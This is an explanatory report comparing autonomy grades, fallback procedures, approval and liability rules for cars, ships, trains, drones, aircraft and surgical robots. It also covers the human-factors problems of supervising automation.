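A surgical robot at a higher autonomy level does not always need less supervision. A Level 3 robot can perform an approved task without close oversight, whereas a Level 4 robot works under a doctor's supervision. The Level 4 robot has authority over more important decisions, so the doctor has more reason to pay attention. The level therefore does not measure how much free time the surgeon gains.

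The levels contain little about fallback. At Level 2, the surgeon intervenes as needed, but the scale doesn't specify how quickly, and no level requires the robot to reach a safe state by itself. It also isn't obvious what that state would be. A car can often pull over and stop, but a robot that stops halfway through repairing an artery may leave the patient bleeding.

The surgical levels don't take the patient's condition into account. A robot that can stitch only healthy, motionless tissue and one that can stitch a bleeding bowel that moves with every breath could both be at Level 2, although the second has a much harder job. One remedy would be to specify an operational design domain (ODD) for each robot, meaning the conditions it is designed to work in, such as adults with no scars from earlier abdominal surgery.

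ALFUS might suit surgery even better, and NIST includes medicine among its uses. The ALFUS list of factors that make an environment complex includes changes the system itself causes. A surgical robot causes such changes constantly, because each cut or stitch alters the tissue it has to work on next.

### The scales side by side

Industries have mostly set autonomy levels to suit their own needs. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that levels from other modes of transport are not considered directly transferable to ships because the maritime environment is so different. The table below therefore shows which parts of the yardstick each scheme covers, without matching one scale's levels to another's. "Empty" means that the scheme's grades or categories don't cover that part, even if another document does.

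| Scheme | Task | Human role | Fallback duty | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | Empty | Who decides, approves or finds out | Empty | Empty |
| Road levels, 0 to 5 | Parts of driving, or all of it | Drive, monitor, stand by or nothing | Driver, standby user or system | Limited or unlimited ODD |
| Rail grades, GoA0 to GoA4 | Twelve functions | Functions left to staff | Emergencies only | Empty |
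| Ship degrees of 2018, 1 to 4 | Control of the whole ship | Where people are and whether they control the ship | Crew ready to take control at Degrees 1 and 2 | Empty |
| MASS Code modes | Each function by name | Who performs and supervises each function | People ready to take over, and fallback states | ODD for each system, envelope for the ship |
| FAA categories | One task at a time | Perform, supervise or neither | Pilot, unless the task is autonomous | Some conditions or all |
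| EASA AI levels, 0 to 3B | From gathering information to acting | How much authority the user keeps | User can override up to 3A | Empty |
| ALFUS | Difficulty of the mission | How much the system does without people | Empty | Difficulty of the environment |
| JARUS levels, 0 to 5 | One function at a time | Perform, share, monitor, be available or nothing | Person up to Level 4 | ODD for each function |
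| Medical robot levels, 0 to 5 | From one movement to a whole operation | Control, start, approve, supervise or nothing | Surgeon intervenes at Level 2 | Empty |

The environment column is empty in five of the ten rows, more than any other column. The gap matters less for metros, whose standard assumes an exclusive guideway, and for AI in aviation, where applicants must describe the conditions of use elsewhere. It matters more for medical robots, because two machines at the same level may be suitable for very different patients. The fallback column is empty in only two rows, but several of its entries identify a person who can step in and don't specify how much time that person will have or what they must achieve.

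## Who acts when the machine reaches its limits?

Regulations, operating procedures and accident reports contain the details of fallback that the scales leave out. Industries differ in how a system detects a limit, who finds out, how much time they have to respond, what state the machine ends up in, and how normal work resumes.

### A car that asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and controls its speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. These systems correspond roughly to Level 3 on the road scale. The original rules limited them to 60 km/h, but the current ones allow up to 130 km/h.

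The system must continuously check itself for failures and confirm that its sensors still work properly. It issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over, when it reaches a limit known in advance, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway, or one that comes up on the way, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load that falls off a truck. The car's displays immediately suspend whatever the driver was watching, though the rule has no effect on a phone in the driver's hand.

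If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. In ten seconds, a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h. The system can issue the demand earlier for a motorway exit, but when lane markings disappear, it may have to drive those 360 metres in the conditions that triggered the demand. A driver who has been reading may also not be able to use the ten seconds well.

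Some events leave no time to ask a person to take over. A severe failure can trigger the manoeuvre immediately, and if a collision is imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself.

The car may stop on the hard shoulder, beside the road, in the slowest lane or in its own lane. To operate above 60 km/h, a system must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. This makes sense because a stationary car is a much greater hazard on a fast motorway than in a traffic jam. After the stop, the system switches off and the car stays there until a person moves it.

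The regulation therefore requires more than Level 3, where the system may have no fallback if the standby user is asleep. Under the United Nations rules, the driver gets the first chance to act. The system must act if the driver does not, although a person still has to get the car off the motorway.

### A ship with several layers of fallback

IMO's MASS Code separates a problem with one system from a problem with the whole ship. It describes four stages:

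- *Normal operation*: the ship is within its operational envelope, the limits set for the ship as a whole.
- *Degraded state*: one system has left its ODD, but the ship can stay within its envelope.
- *Fallback state*: the ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a state that its designers defined in advance.
- *Contingency plan*: the situation has gone beyond what the fallback states cover, and emergency procedures begin.

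Suppose a ship with no one aboard is crossing a bay, supervised by an operator ashore. Heavy rain blinds the camera that picks out small boats. The camera has left its ODD, but the ship still has radar and the operator slows it down, so it continues in a degraded state. Then the connection to the shore fails. Without the camera or the operator, the ship cannot continue within its envelope, so it stops and drops anchor, which is its fallback state. If the ship drags its anchor towards rocks, the contingency plan might be to call a tug.

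All of this depends on the ship detecting that something is wrong. Each autonomous or remotely operated system should be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, and there should be an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD. Some limits are easier to detect than others. A camera can register that rain has blocked its view, but if it misses an unlit rowing boat, its image still looks normal.

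The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state, and there should also be an alert if it needs to enter one but cannot. The Code says people should have "ample time" to understand the situation and take control, but it doesn't specify how many seconds. A single number would be hard to choose because a ship might have an hour in the open ocean and a minute in a harbour.

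Where the risk assessment calls for it, a ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at any time during normal operation. Independence matters more than the number of states. An engine failure, for example, rules out both holding position with the propellers and sailing slowly to sheltered water. Anchoring doesn't need the engine, but it needs shallow enough water. The available fallback states can therefore change during a voyage, and IMO's model record has room for these differences and for the order in which a ship should try its options.

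The actions for entering and leaving a fallback state should also be defined and testable in advance. For example, an inspector could cut the connection to a ship during a trial and check whether it anchors. Relying on the operator to improvise would not meet this standard. Tests cover only failures that somebody thought of, which is one reason to have contingency plans as well.

Recovery is part of the plan from the start. For example, if a security breach cuts communications, the ship should have enough power to remain in its fallback state until secure control returns.

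### Why a train usually stops

A train has an easier fallback than a ship because it can usually just brake. The rails hold it in place, and the signalling system keeps other trains away. Engineers can also design the brakes to come on when power or a control signal is lost, so that many failures stop the train without any decision by a computer.

If a train stops in a tunnel during a fire, however, passengers may have to walk through smoke along a narrow path, far from an exit. Continuing to the next station is generally better, because passengers can leave more easily and firefighters can reach the train. An unattended train therefore cannot brake at every alarm. The train or someone in the control centre has to distinguish a fire from other faults, and the train must still be able to move.

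Restarting can be dangerous too. In 2021 an earthquake derailed an automatic train near Tokyo. About ten minutes later, a dispatcher switched the power rails back on to move the train to a station by remote control, and sparks and smoke came from under the floor. The people responsible for recovery need to know the train's condition, which is harder to assess when none of them is on board.

### The train that left in the wrong direction

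The Yokohama Seaside Line in Japan has run trains without staff on board since 1994. On 1 June 2019, one of them left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction, ran about 24 metres and hit the buffer at the end of the track. Seventeen of its 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously.

A broken cable caused the accident, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021). The train had one cable for outbound travel and another for inbound, and whichever was live set the direction in which the motors turned. Vibration had rubbed the outbound cable against a steel edge until its insulation wore through. The cable failed during an outbound trip about an hour before the accident, but the train kept going because the motor controller kept the last direction it had received. The return trip used the inbound cable and was also uneventful.

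At Shin-Sugita, the train had to change to the outbound direction again. The inbound cable went dead as it should, and the outbound cable was already dead. Three parts of the system then had different information:

| Part of the system | Where it got the direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control equipment on the ground | A separate cable that selected the leading car | Registered the train as outbound |
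| Motor controller | Its memory, because both direction cables were dead | Drove the train inbound |
| Reverse-running detector | The same two dead cables | Had no direction to compare with the movement, so did not brake |

The dispatchers had no warning before departure. The train started at 20:14:57 and reached 25 km/h eight seconds later, just before it hit a buffer built for impacts of up to 10 km/h. It had about six times the energy the buffer was designed to absorb. An overrun protection zone didn't prevent the collision because the antenna that would have triggered it was at the other end of the train and entered the zone only after the impact.

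This was a failure of detection. The train was already in a safe state, standing at a platform with its brakes on, and it moved because nothing compared the direction registered by the ground equipment with the direction of the motors. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that six other operators of unattended trains made this comparison and would not let a train move if the signals disagreed. Even the line's own older trains would have stayed still, because their motor controllers did not store the last direction.

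The reverse-running detector was meant to provide extra protection, but it depended on the same cables as the motor controller, so it would fail the test of independence that the MASS Code applies to a ship's fallback states.

On a train with a crew, someone would be expected to notice that it was going the wrong way and brake. The Board points out that without a crew, the system as a whole has to do this. The rail grades have no row for this or for detecting a collision. A driver does many such things without anyone listing them, so a list of the driver's official functions can leave out things a machine must do.

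### Why an aircraft needs somewhere to land

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. Any fallback in flight therefore has to end with a landing, so the aircraft needs a suitable place to land and enough energy to get there.

The typical problem for drones is a lost link, which means the radio connection to the pilot has failed. The pilot may know immediately but can no longer control the drone. Operators therefore program a lost-link procedure before take-off. If no signal arrives for a set number of seconds, the drone might climb to a chosen height, circle while it tries to reconnect, then fly back to its launch point and land. Larger drones can also transmit a code that alerts air traffic controllers to the lost link.

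Even a drone that a pilot flies entirely by hand, or a crewless ship that someone steers from an office, may need a fallback that works without a human. A system can therefore have a low autonomy level in normal operation and a high one in an emergency.

The procedure also has to fit the location. If the power-line drone from the previous section loses its link beneath a cable, it shouldn't start by climbing. Flying home may not work either, because the valley walls can block both the radio link and the GPS signals the drone needs to navigate, even though the two systems seem independent.

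Emergency automatic landing reverses the usual roles by making the machine the human's fallback. Garmin's Autoland system can take full control of a small aircraft, choose an airport, inform air traffic control and land. Its first emergency use was on 20 December 2025 near Denver, in a twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). The aircraft dated from 1984, and King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that a workshop had added Autoland ten months earlier.

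Garmin Autoland switched itself on after a King Air B200 lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* explains that the pilots were conscious and could have disengaged the system, but chose to monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt. Thurber (2025) reports in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without a pressurised cabin.

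Automatic activation is especially useful when cabin pressure fails, because lack of oxygen impairs judgement and pilots may not notice that they have reached their limits. It can also confuse people on the ground, because controllers can't easily tell whether silent pilots are unconscious or watching the system fly. In one case, air traffic control had lost contact with the pilot, and AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, before an update described a conscious decision by the crew.

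The landing is good evidence that Autoland works in a real emergency. It is weaker evidence about the case Autoland exists for, in which nobody on board can fly, because these pilots could have taken over if the system had made a mistake.

### What a surgical robot leaves unfinished

When a surgical robot reaches a limit, it can pause or withdraw its tool. Pausing prevents another wrong cut and gives the surgeon time to look. But the patient's breathing still moves the tissue, so a needle held rigidly in the bowel could tear it.

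Withdrawing the tool removes that danger and makes room for the surgeon's hands or another instrument. But if the robot is holding a blood vessel closed, letting go would start the bleeding again. The safer choice depends on what the tool is doing, so one rule would not suit every fault.

When a surgical robot stops partway through an operation, someone still has to finish it. Suppose the robot stops after six of the twelve stitches needed to close a bowel. The remaining gap can leak, so the patient isn't stable even if the robot is. The surgeon has to find out which stitches are sound and place the rest, perhaps by hand through a larger cut. That requires the right instruments in the room and a surgeon who can still do the operation without the robot.

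### What a safe fallback needs

The table shows typical arrangements. Only the first two rows follow a specific set of rules for fallback.

| Machine | How it detects a limit | Who finds out | Time available | State reached | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car with automated lane keeping | Continuous self-checks | Driver | Usually at least 10 seconds | Stopped on the shoulder or in a lane | Driver moves the car |
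| Ship under the MASS Code | Each system checks its ODD | Crew and remote operators | "Ample", with no fixed number | Predefined, such as at anchor | Ship returns to its envelope |
| Unattended train | Checks on the train and the ground | Control centre | Long after a safe stop, short in a fire | Stopped, or at the next station | Control centre or staff sent to the train |
| Drone with a lost link | No signal for a set time | Remote pilot, perhaps air traffic control | Until the battery or fuel runs out | Landed | Link returns, or someone collects the drone |
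| Surgical robot | Sensors or the surgeon | Surgeon | Depends on the patient | Tool still or withdrawn | Surgeon finishes the operation |

The first requirement is a safe state that the machine can still reach after the failure. A car that can't change lanes can't reach the hard shoulder, and an aircraft without enough fuel can't reach an airport. The machine must also be able to stay there until help arrives. A stopped train can often wait for hours, while a hovering drone may have only minutes.

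Detecting the problem, responding to it and completing the manoeuvre must also take less time in total than the problem takes to cause harm. At Yokohama there were about eight seconds for all three, so even an alert dispatcher might not have been fast enough. An automatic check before departure would not have had this time limit.

These two requirements can conflict, because a better state often takes longer to reach. Stopping in the lane is quicker than crossing to the shoulder, and stopping in a tunnel is quicker than continuing to a station. A good fallback rule therefore has to account for both what has failed and where the machine is. For a software agent halfway through a series of payments, it may not even be clear which state is safe.

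Finally, someone must be able to recover from the state. They need to know what happened, have the skill and equipment to deal with it, and be able to reach the machine or control it remotely. Even the highest grades require this. A Level 4 car can pull over without help, but if its steering has failed, somebody still has to fetch it.

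## How did the grades become tied to approval and liability?

Most autonomy grades began as descriptions. The 2018 edition of *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* sets out the road levels, and its first guiding principle is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". It imposes no requirements on driving systems. But one of its stated purposes is to answer questions of scope for people who write laws and regulations, so SAE International evidently expected lawmakers to use its vocabulary.

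A grade can gain legal force through three links:

- *Proof*: the grade decides what a maker or operator must show before anyone may use the machine.
- *Licensing*: the grade decides which people or companies need a licence or permit.
- *Liability*: the grade decides who pays compensation, or faces punishment, after an accident.

A country can tie grades to approval without tying them to liability, or the reverse. For example, it might require more tests of a drone that flies unsupervised but still make the drone's owner pay for every crash.

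### Germany's rules for Levels 3 and 4

Germany added rules for Level 3 cars to its Road Traffic Act in 2017 and for Level 4 cars in 2021. The Act uses words instead of SAE's numbers, and lawyers have disagreed about which words match which levels. The 2017 rules cover "highly or fully automated" driving. The law firm Gleiss Lutz took "highly automated" to mean Level 3 and "fully automated" to mean Level 4. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, puts both at Level 3. The law's drafters had relied on a separate German scale with its own stages 3 and 4.

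In January 2026 the government proposed replacing both terms with "automated driving". The Bundestag passed the bill with changes on 26 March, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The Bundesrat, the upper house, consented on 8 May.

The confusion probably did little harm, because the Act also lists what a system must be able to do. A Level 3 system has to follow traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, and recognise early enough when a person needs to drive. A Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It also has a *technical supervisor*, a person outside the car who can switch the system off or approve a manoeuvre when the car is stuck. The system must refuse any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes that would endanger people.

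Under German law, the authorities must approve the roads a Level 4 car uses as well as the car itself. The Library of Congress (2021) translates the legal definition as a vehicle that can drive itself "within a defined operating area". Part of the operational design domain (ODD) is therefore an area that needs official approval.

Compensation depends much less on the level. The keeper of a car, who is usually its owner, is liable for the harm it causes even without being at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the claim. If a car hits a van while a Level 3 feature is driving in a traffic jam, the van's owner can claim from the car's insurer without finding out whether a person or a computer was driving. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The research service considers the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers the largest unsolved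 liability problem.

The level has more effect on what counts as a person's fault. German law presumes that the driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise. At Level 3, drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but they must take over without delay when the system prompts them or when they should notice a problem themselves. The car records when the system was on and when it prompted the driver, so there is evidence of whether the prompt or the driver's response came late. According to an official Bundestag paper on the 2017 rules, looking away can still be negligent in a car that has only assistance features. At Level 4, no presumption of fault applies to the technical supervisor, so an injured person who sued the supervisor would have to prove carelessness.

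One liability cap does depend on the grade. The 2017 amendment doubled the cap on the keeper's no-fault liability for personal injury to €10 million when the car has highly or fully automated functions, according to CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*.

Legal recognition has not been enough to create a market for Level 3. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them because of high costs and low demand.

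### The United Kingdom's threshold

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* has no numbered levels. It has a *self-driving test*, which a vehicle either passes or fails. To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that its makers intend to let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. The Act defines these three words:

- *Autonomously*: equipment controls the vehicle, and no individual monitors it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention.
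- *Safely*: the vehicle travels to an acceptably safe standard.
- *Legally*: the risk that it commits a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

The test applies to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass only for daylight driving on motorways. A car that needs its driver to watch the road fails everywhere, even if the driver almost never has to act. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), the government's explanatory notes, confirms this reading.

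On the road scale, the threshold lies between Levels 2 and 3. A manufacturer that improves a car from Level 1 to Level 2 gains nothing under the Act, because the driver is still responsible for everything. Above the threshold, the Act separates features by whether any part of the journey needs a driver. A *user-in-charge* feature drives for only part of a journey, such as the motorway section, and needs someone on board who can drive the rest. A *no-user-in-charge* feature, such as the one in a driverless airport shuttle, handles the entire journey.

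These categories don't correspond to Levels 3 and 4. A Level 4 motorway feature that can always pull over by itself is still a user-in-charge feature if somebody has to drive home from the exit. A basic Level 3 feature might not qualify at all, because the government must set requirements for dealing safely with a user who ignores a request to take over. Regulation 157 has a similar requirement.

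Suppose a woman is reading in the driver's seat while an authorised feature drives, and the car breaks the speed limit. She is the *user-in-charge*, and she commits no offence, because the Act gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car is driving. If the car signals her to take over and she has not done so by the end of the transition period, she loses that immunity, except for an offence that results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. The immunity doesn't cover drunkenness, because that concerns the driver's condition. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car where it has parked illegally. If she relies on the immunity in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

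Responsibility for the speeding passes to the *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that every authorised vehicle must have. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the competence to keep the vehicle meeting the self-driving test. It can face civil sanctions, and the government may suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation after a single traffic infraction.

A journey without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator, who is responsible for detecting and responding to problems. Running a driverless vehicle without this oversight is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, or up to life if the vehicle kills someone.

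Crossing the threshold therefore changes what a company must prove, who needs a licence and who can be punished. Compensation comes under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible. That scheme has had little chance to work because it depended on an official list of automated vehicles, which was still empty in June 2026, according to Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026).

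Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025) praises the UK Act for regulating companies before harm occurs and contrasts it with laws in Germany and Sweden that distribute liability. The contrast is fair for criminal responsibility, which the UK Act covers much more fully, but less fair for safety approval, because Germany also approves the vehicle and its operating area in advance.

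Most of the UK scheme was not in operation by late 2026. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the statement would come before it in 2027. Under the draft standard, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Full implementation, including authorisation, should follow in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

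Some parts of the UK's self-driving regime started earlier. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services came into force on 15 May 2026, and applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to UK users as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous" unless the government has listed or authorised it. They may still advertise "autonomous emergency braking", as long as they don't suggest that the whole car drives itself.

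### The UN's global rules

National approvals are a problem for carmakers that want to sell the same car in many countries. On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted global rules for automated driving. It voted twice because the countries involved belong to two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that vehicles made in one country under the 1958 treaty can be sold in the others without further checks. The 1998 treaty, which covers the United States, China and Canada, has no mutual recognition.

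The rules apply to systems that can perform the entire dynamic driving task. This sets the threshold at Level 3, roughly the same as in the UK Act, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the systems as "fully autonomous". The version under the 1958 treaty, Regulation No. 185, covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

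Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main evidence in the proposal: the company's safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. A safety case can accommodate very different designs, but "unreasonable" has no simple numerical meaning, so much depends on who assesses the argument.

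In December 2026 the UN rules were not yet in force, but officials expected them to take effect in January 2027. Even then, a country's own traffic law will determine who is responsible when a car breaks the rules.

### Rail grades and missing staff

The rail grades are more closely tied to what an operator has to prove. IEC 62267 applies to trains at GoA3 and GoA4 and sets the safety requirements needed to compensate for the absence of a driver or attendant. An operator that moves a metro from GoA2 to GoA3 has to show what will protect people on the track once no driver is watching. A move to GoA4 raises further questions, such as who will help passengers out of a smoky carriage.

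The operator answers these questions with a hazard analysis of the particular line. One GoA4 line might rely on platform doors and another on sensors that detect someone falling from the platform. The grade determines which risks need a new safeguard, but the evidence has to come from the line itself. As the Yokohama accident showed, the analysis should cover more than the functions in the grade table.

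The grade also affects licensing, because it determines which staff are on the train. In the European Union, main-line drivers need both a licence and a certificate for the trains and routes they drive. Driverless operation eliminates that licensed job, but control-centre staff still need training to deal with a stranded train.

Compensation doesn't usually depend on the grade. An injured passenger generally claims against the railway company, with or without a driver in the cab.

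### Certificates for ships and control rooms

Because the MASS Code has no grades, approval depends on which functions are autonomous or remotely operated. A ship with an autonomous navigation system and an ordinary engine room has to meet the chapter on navigation but may not have to meet the one on machinery. The ship must meet the same safety standard as a conventional ship.

The IMO provides for two main certificates. Each ship should have a MASS Safety Certificate, with a record of its concept of operations, its division of tasks, any gaps in the existing rules, and the remote operations centres that may run it. Each centre should have a separate certificate for every ship it operates. Operators have limited attention, so if a centre's staff have approval to control one ship and the company adds a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

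The approval process has five steps:

1. The company develops a preliminary design.
2. The flag state approves it.
3. The company tests the ship and its systems, partly in simulation.
4. The flag state gives final approval.
5. The ship operates, subject to conditions and regular surveys.

The steps may overlap. Once its individual systems have passed their tests, a ship can begin sailing during the third step with a provisional certificate, but only for a set period and in a set area. After the ship enters service, a major software update can lead to another survey, and a change to the concept of operations means repeating the affected part of the risk assessment.

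The Code requires a human master in every mode, whereas under the UK's approach to cars, responsibility for the driving can move from a person to a company. Having a named master makes it clear who is in charge, but who pays for a collision still depends on other treaties and national law.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes an experience-building phase, in which governments will submit data on how the Code works in practice. IMO planned to resume work on the framework for this phase in December 2026 and to develop a mandatory code in 2028. It expects to adopt the mandatory code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

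### Landing in fog

Aviation has a much older way of tying automation to approval. A British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a commercial passenger flight in June 1965, and regulators now divide landings in poor visibility into three categories. The usual limits are:

| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | At least 200 feet | At least 550 metres |
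| II | From 100 to just under 200 feet | At least 300 metres |
| III | Below 100 feet, or none | Below 300 metres, with a minimum in each approval |

The *decision height* is the height at which the pilots must climb away unless they can see enough to continue. The *runway visual range* is how far a pilot can see along the runway. The categories therefore grade the conditions rather than the autopilot. An aircraft can land itself in the same way in clear weather and in thick fog, but only the landing in fog needs Category III approval.

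Approval for thicker fog also depends on what happens if the equipment fails. A *fail-passive* system leaves the aircraft steady after a failure but can't complete the landing automatically. A *fail-operational* system can still land the aircraft automatically after a component fails. If part of the autopilot fails 40 feet above a runway the pilots can't see, pilots with a fail-passive system have to take over at once and climb away, while a fail-operational system can continue the landing. A landing with no decision height needs a fail-operational system because the pilots don't have to see the runway before touching down.

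Makers have to support these claims with numbers. European criteria, for example, require the average probability of touching down less than 60 metres beyond the start of the runway to be no more than about one in a million. Nobody could establish this with test flights alone, so makers simulate very large numbers of landings with different winds and aircraft weights, and use real flights to check the simulation.

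Approval covers the operating environment, the fallback and the human role as well as the aircraft. The airline needs permission for low-visibility operations, its pilots need training in them and in handling equipment failures, and the runway needs suitable lights and guidance signals. If any of these falls short, the crew has to use a higher visibility limit or land elsewhere.

Neither these categories nor EASA's AI levels determine who compensates passengers. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention governs an airline's liability for injuries, whether a pilot or an autopilot was flying.

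### Surgical robots and their surgeons

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most surgical robots are in the middle class. It doesn't use autonomy levels to decide whether a surgical robot may go on sale. Makers usually seek *510(k) clearance*, which requires showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

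Robots with quite different degrees of autonomy can therefore take the same regulatory route to market. With the Mako system for joint replacement, the surgeon moves the saw and the robot keeps it within a planned boundary. The TSolution One mills the bone by itself along a path the surgeon has planned. Both came to market through 510(k) clearance.

Autonomy can still matter indirectly, because a robot that cuts by itself may raise questions that did not arise with earlier devices. AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet along a planned path, had no suitable predecessor, so in 2017 the FDA authorised its marketing through the *De Novo* route, which is for new devices of low or moderate risk. Makers of later devices can now compare them with AquaBeam.

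Evidence for clearance typically includes laboratory tests and software checks, and sometimes clinical data. High-risk devices need *premarket approval*, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials.

Surgeons don't gain immunity when a robot takes over part of their work. Suppose a surgeon approves a robot's stitching plan, looks away, and doesn't notice the needle tearing the bowel. In a malpractice case, the court would consider whether a reasonably careful surgeon would have kept watching. The robot's autonomy level might help explain what the surgeon expected of it, but it wouldn't transfer responsibility to the manufacturer as the UK Act does for driving.

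The patient could also sue the manufacturer over a defect, but the FDA's review route affects whether that claim can proceed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed such claims under state law for devices with 510(k) clearance. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked most of them for devices with premarket approval. A device's risk class can therefore affect who pays, while its autonomy level has no such effect.

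Hospitals, not the FDA, decide which surgeons may operate with a particular robot. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's risks. The case was about a surgeon's first robotic operation without an experienced colleague supervising.

### Which links each industry has made

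| Industry | What decides how much to prove | Main evidence | Who needs a licence or permission | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars in Germany | Rules for Level 3 or Level 4 | Listed abilities, plus an approved area at Level 4 | Driver at Level 3 | Driver may look away at Level 3; higher cap on compensation |
| Cars in the UK | Self-driving test | Safety comparable to a careful and competent driver | Responsible company, and an operator if there is no user-in-charge | User immune from driving offences |
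| Metros | GoA3 or GoA4 | Hazard analysis of the line | Depends on national law | None from the grade |
| Ships | Autonomous and remote functions | Risk assessment, tests and surveys | Ship and remote operations centre | Master always responsible; compensation under other law |
| Automatic landing | Visibility category | Failure tolerance and landing statistics | Airline and trained crew | None from the category |
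| Surgical robots in the US | Risk and similarity to earlier devices | Comparison with an earlier device, or clinical trials | Surgeon, with the hospital's permission | None from the autonomy level |

Grades are most often linked to the proof required for approval, although for ships and surgical robots an autonomy grade doesn't determine that proof. Grades are rarely linked to liability. Even for cars, the largest legal change comes at the single point where a person no longer has to watch the road, and several steps on the SAE scale make little difference to what a driver must do. Proposals to use a software agent's grade to decide who is liable would therefore need to state clearly whether the user has to watch the agent.

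## What goes wrong when humans supervise or take over?

Most autonomy scales have intermediate grades at which a person must watch the machine, approve its actions or be ready to take over. These grades depend on people doing this well, and psychologists have doubted for more than forty years that they can.

The classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation makes operators worse at the two jobs it leaves them: monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, then leave the operators whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

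### Watching for something rare

Vigilance studies cited by Bainbridge found that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log is an old way to hold their attention, but it often fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

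A lapse of this kind contributed to a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night, with one operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and failed to predict her path. The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit her.

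The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It blamed the operator's distraction but also criticised Uber for doing too little about its operators' complacency. Looking at a phone is a worse failing than letting one's mind wander, but an employer that has people watch a car drive itself for whole shifts should expect some of them to look for something else to do.

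### Trusting a machine too much

Bainbridge also expected operators to stop checking a system that had worked acceptably for a long time. This is overreliance, or trusting a machine more than it deserves. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of overreliance in four transport industries. In one experiment it describes, participants rode in a highly automated car that followed another vehicle into a conflict the car could not resolve. 28% crashed, mainly because they trusted the car.

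The evidence from ships is less clear. When an autopilot failed in a ship simulator, trainee officers with more trust in automation were no slower to notice, and the one who trusted it most noticed fastest. This was a single study, and the review found few others outside road transport and aviation, including only three on rail.

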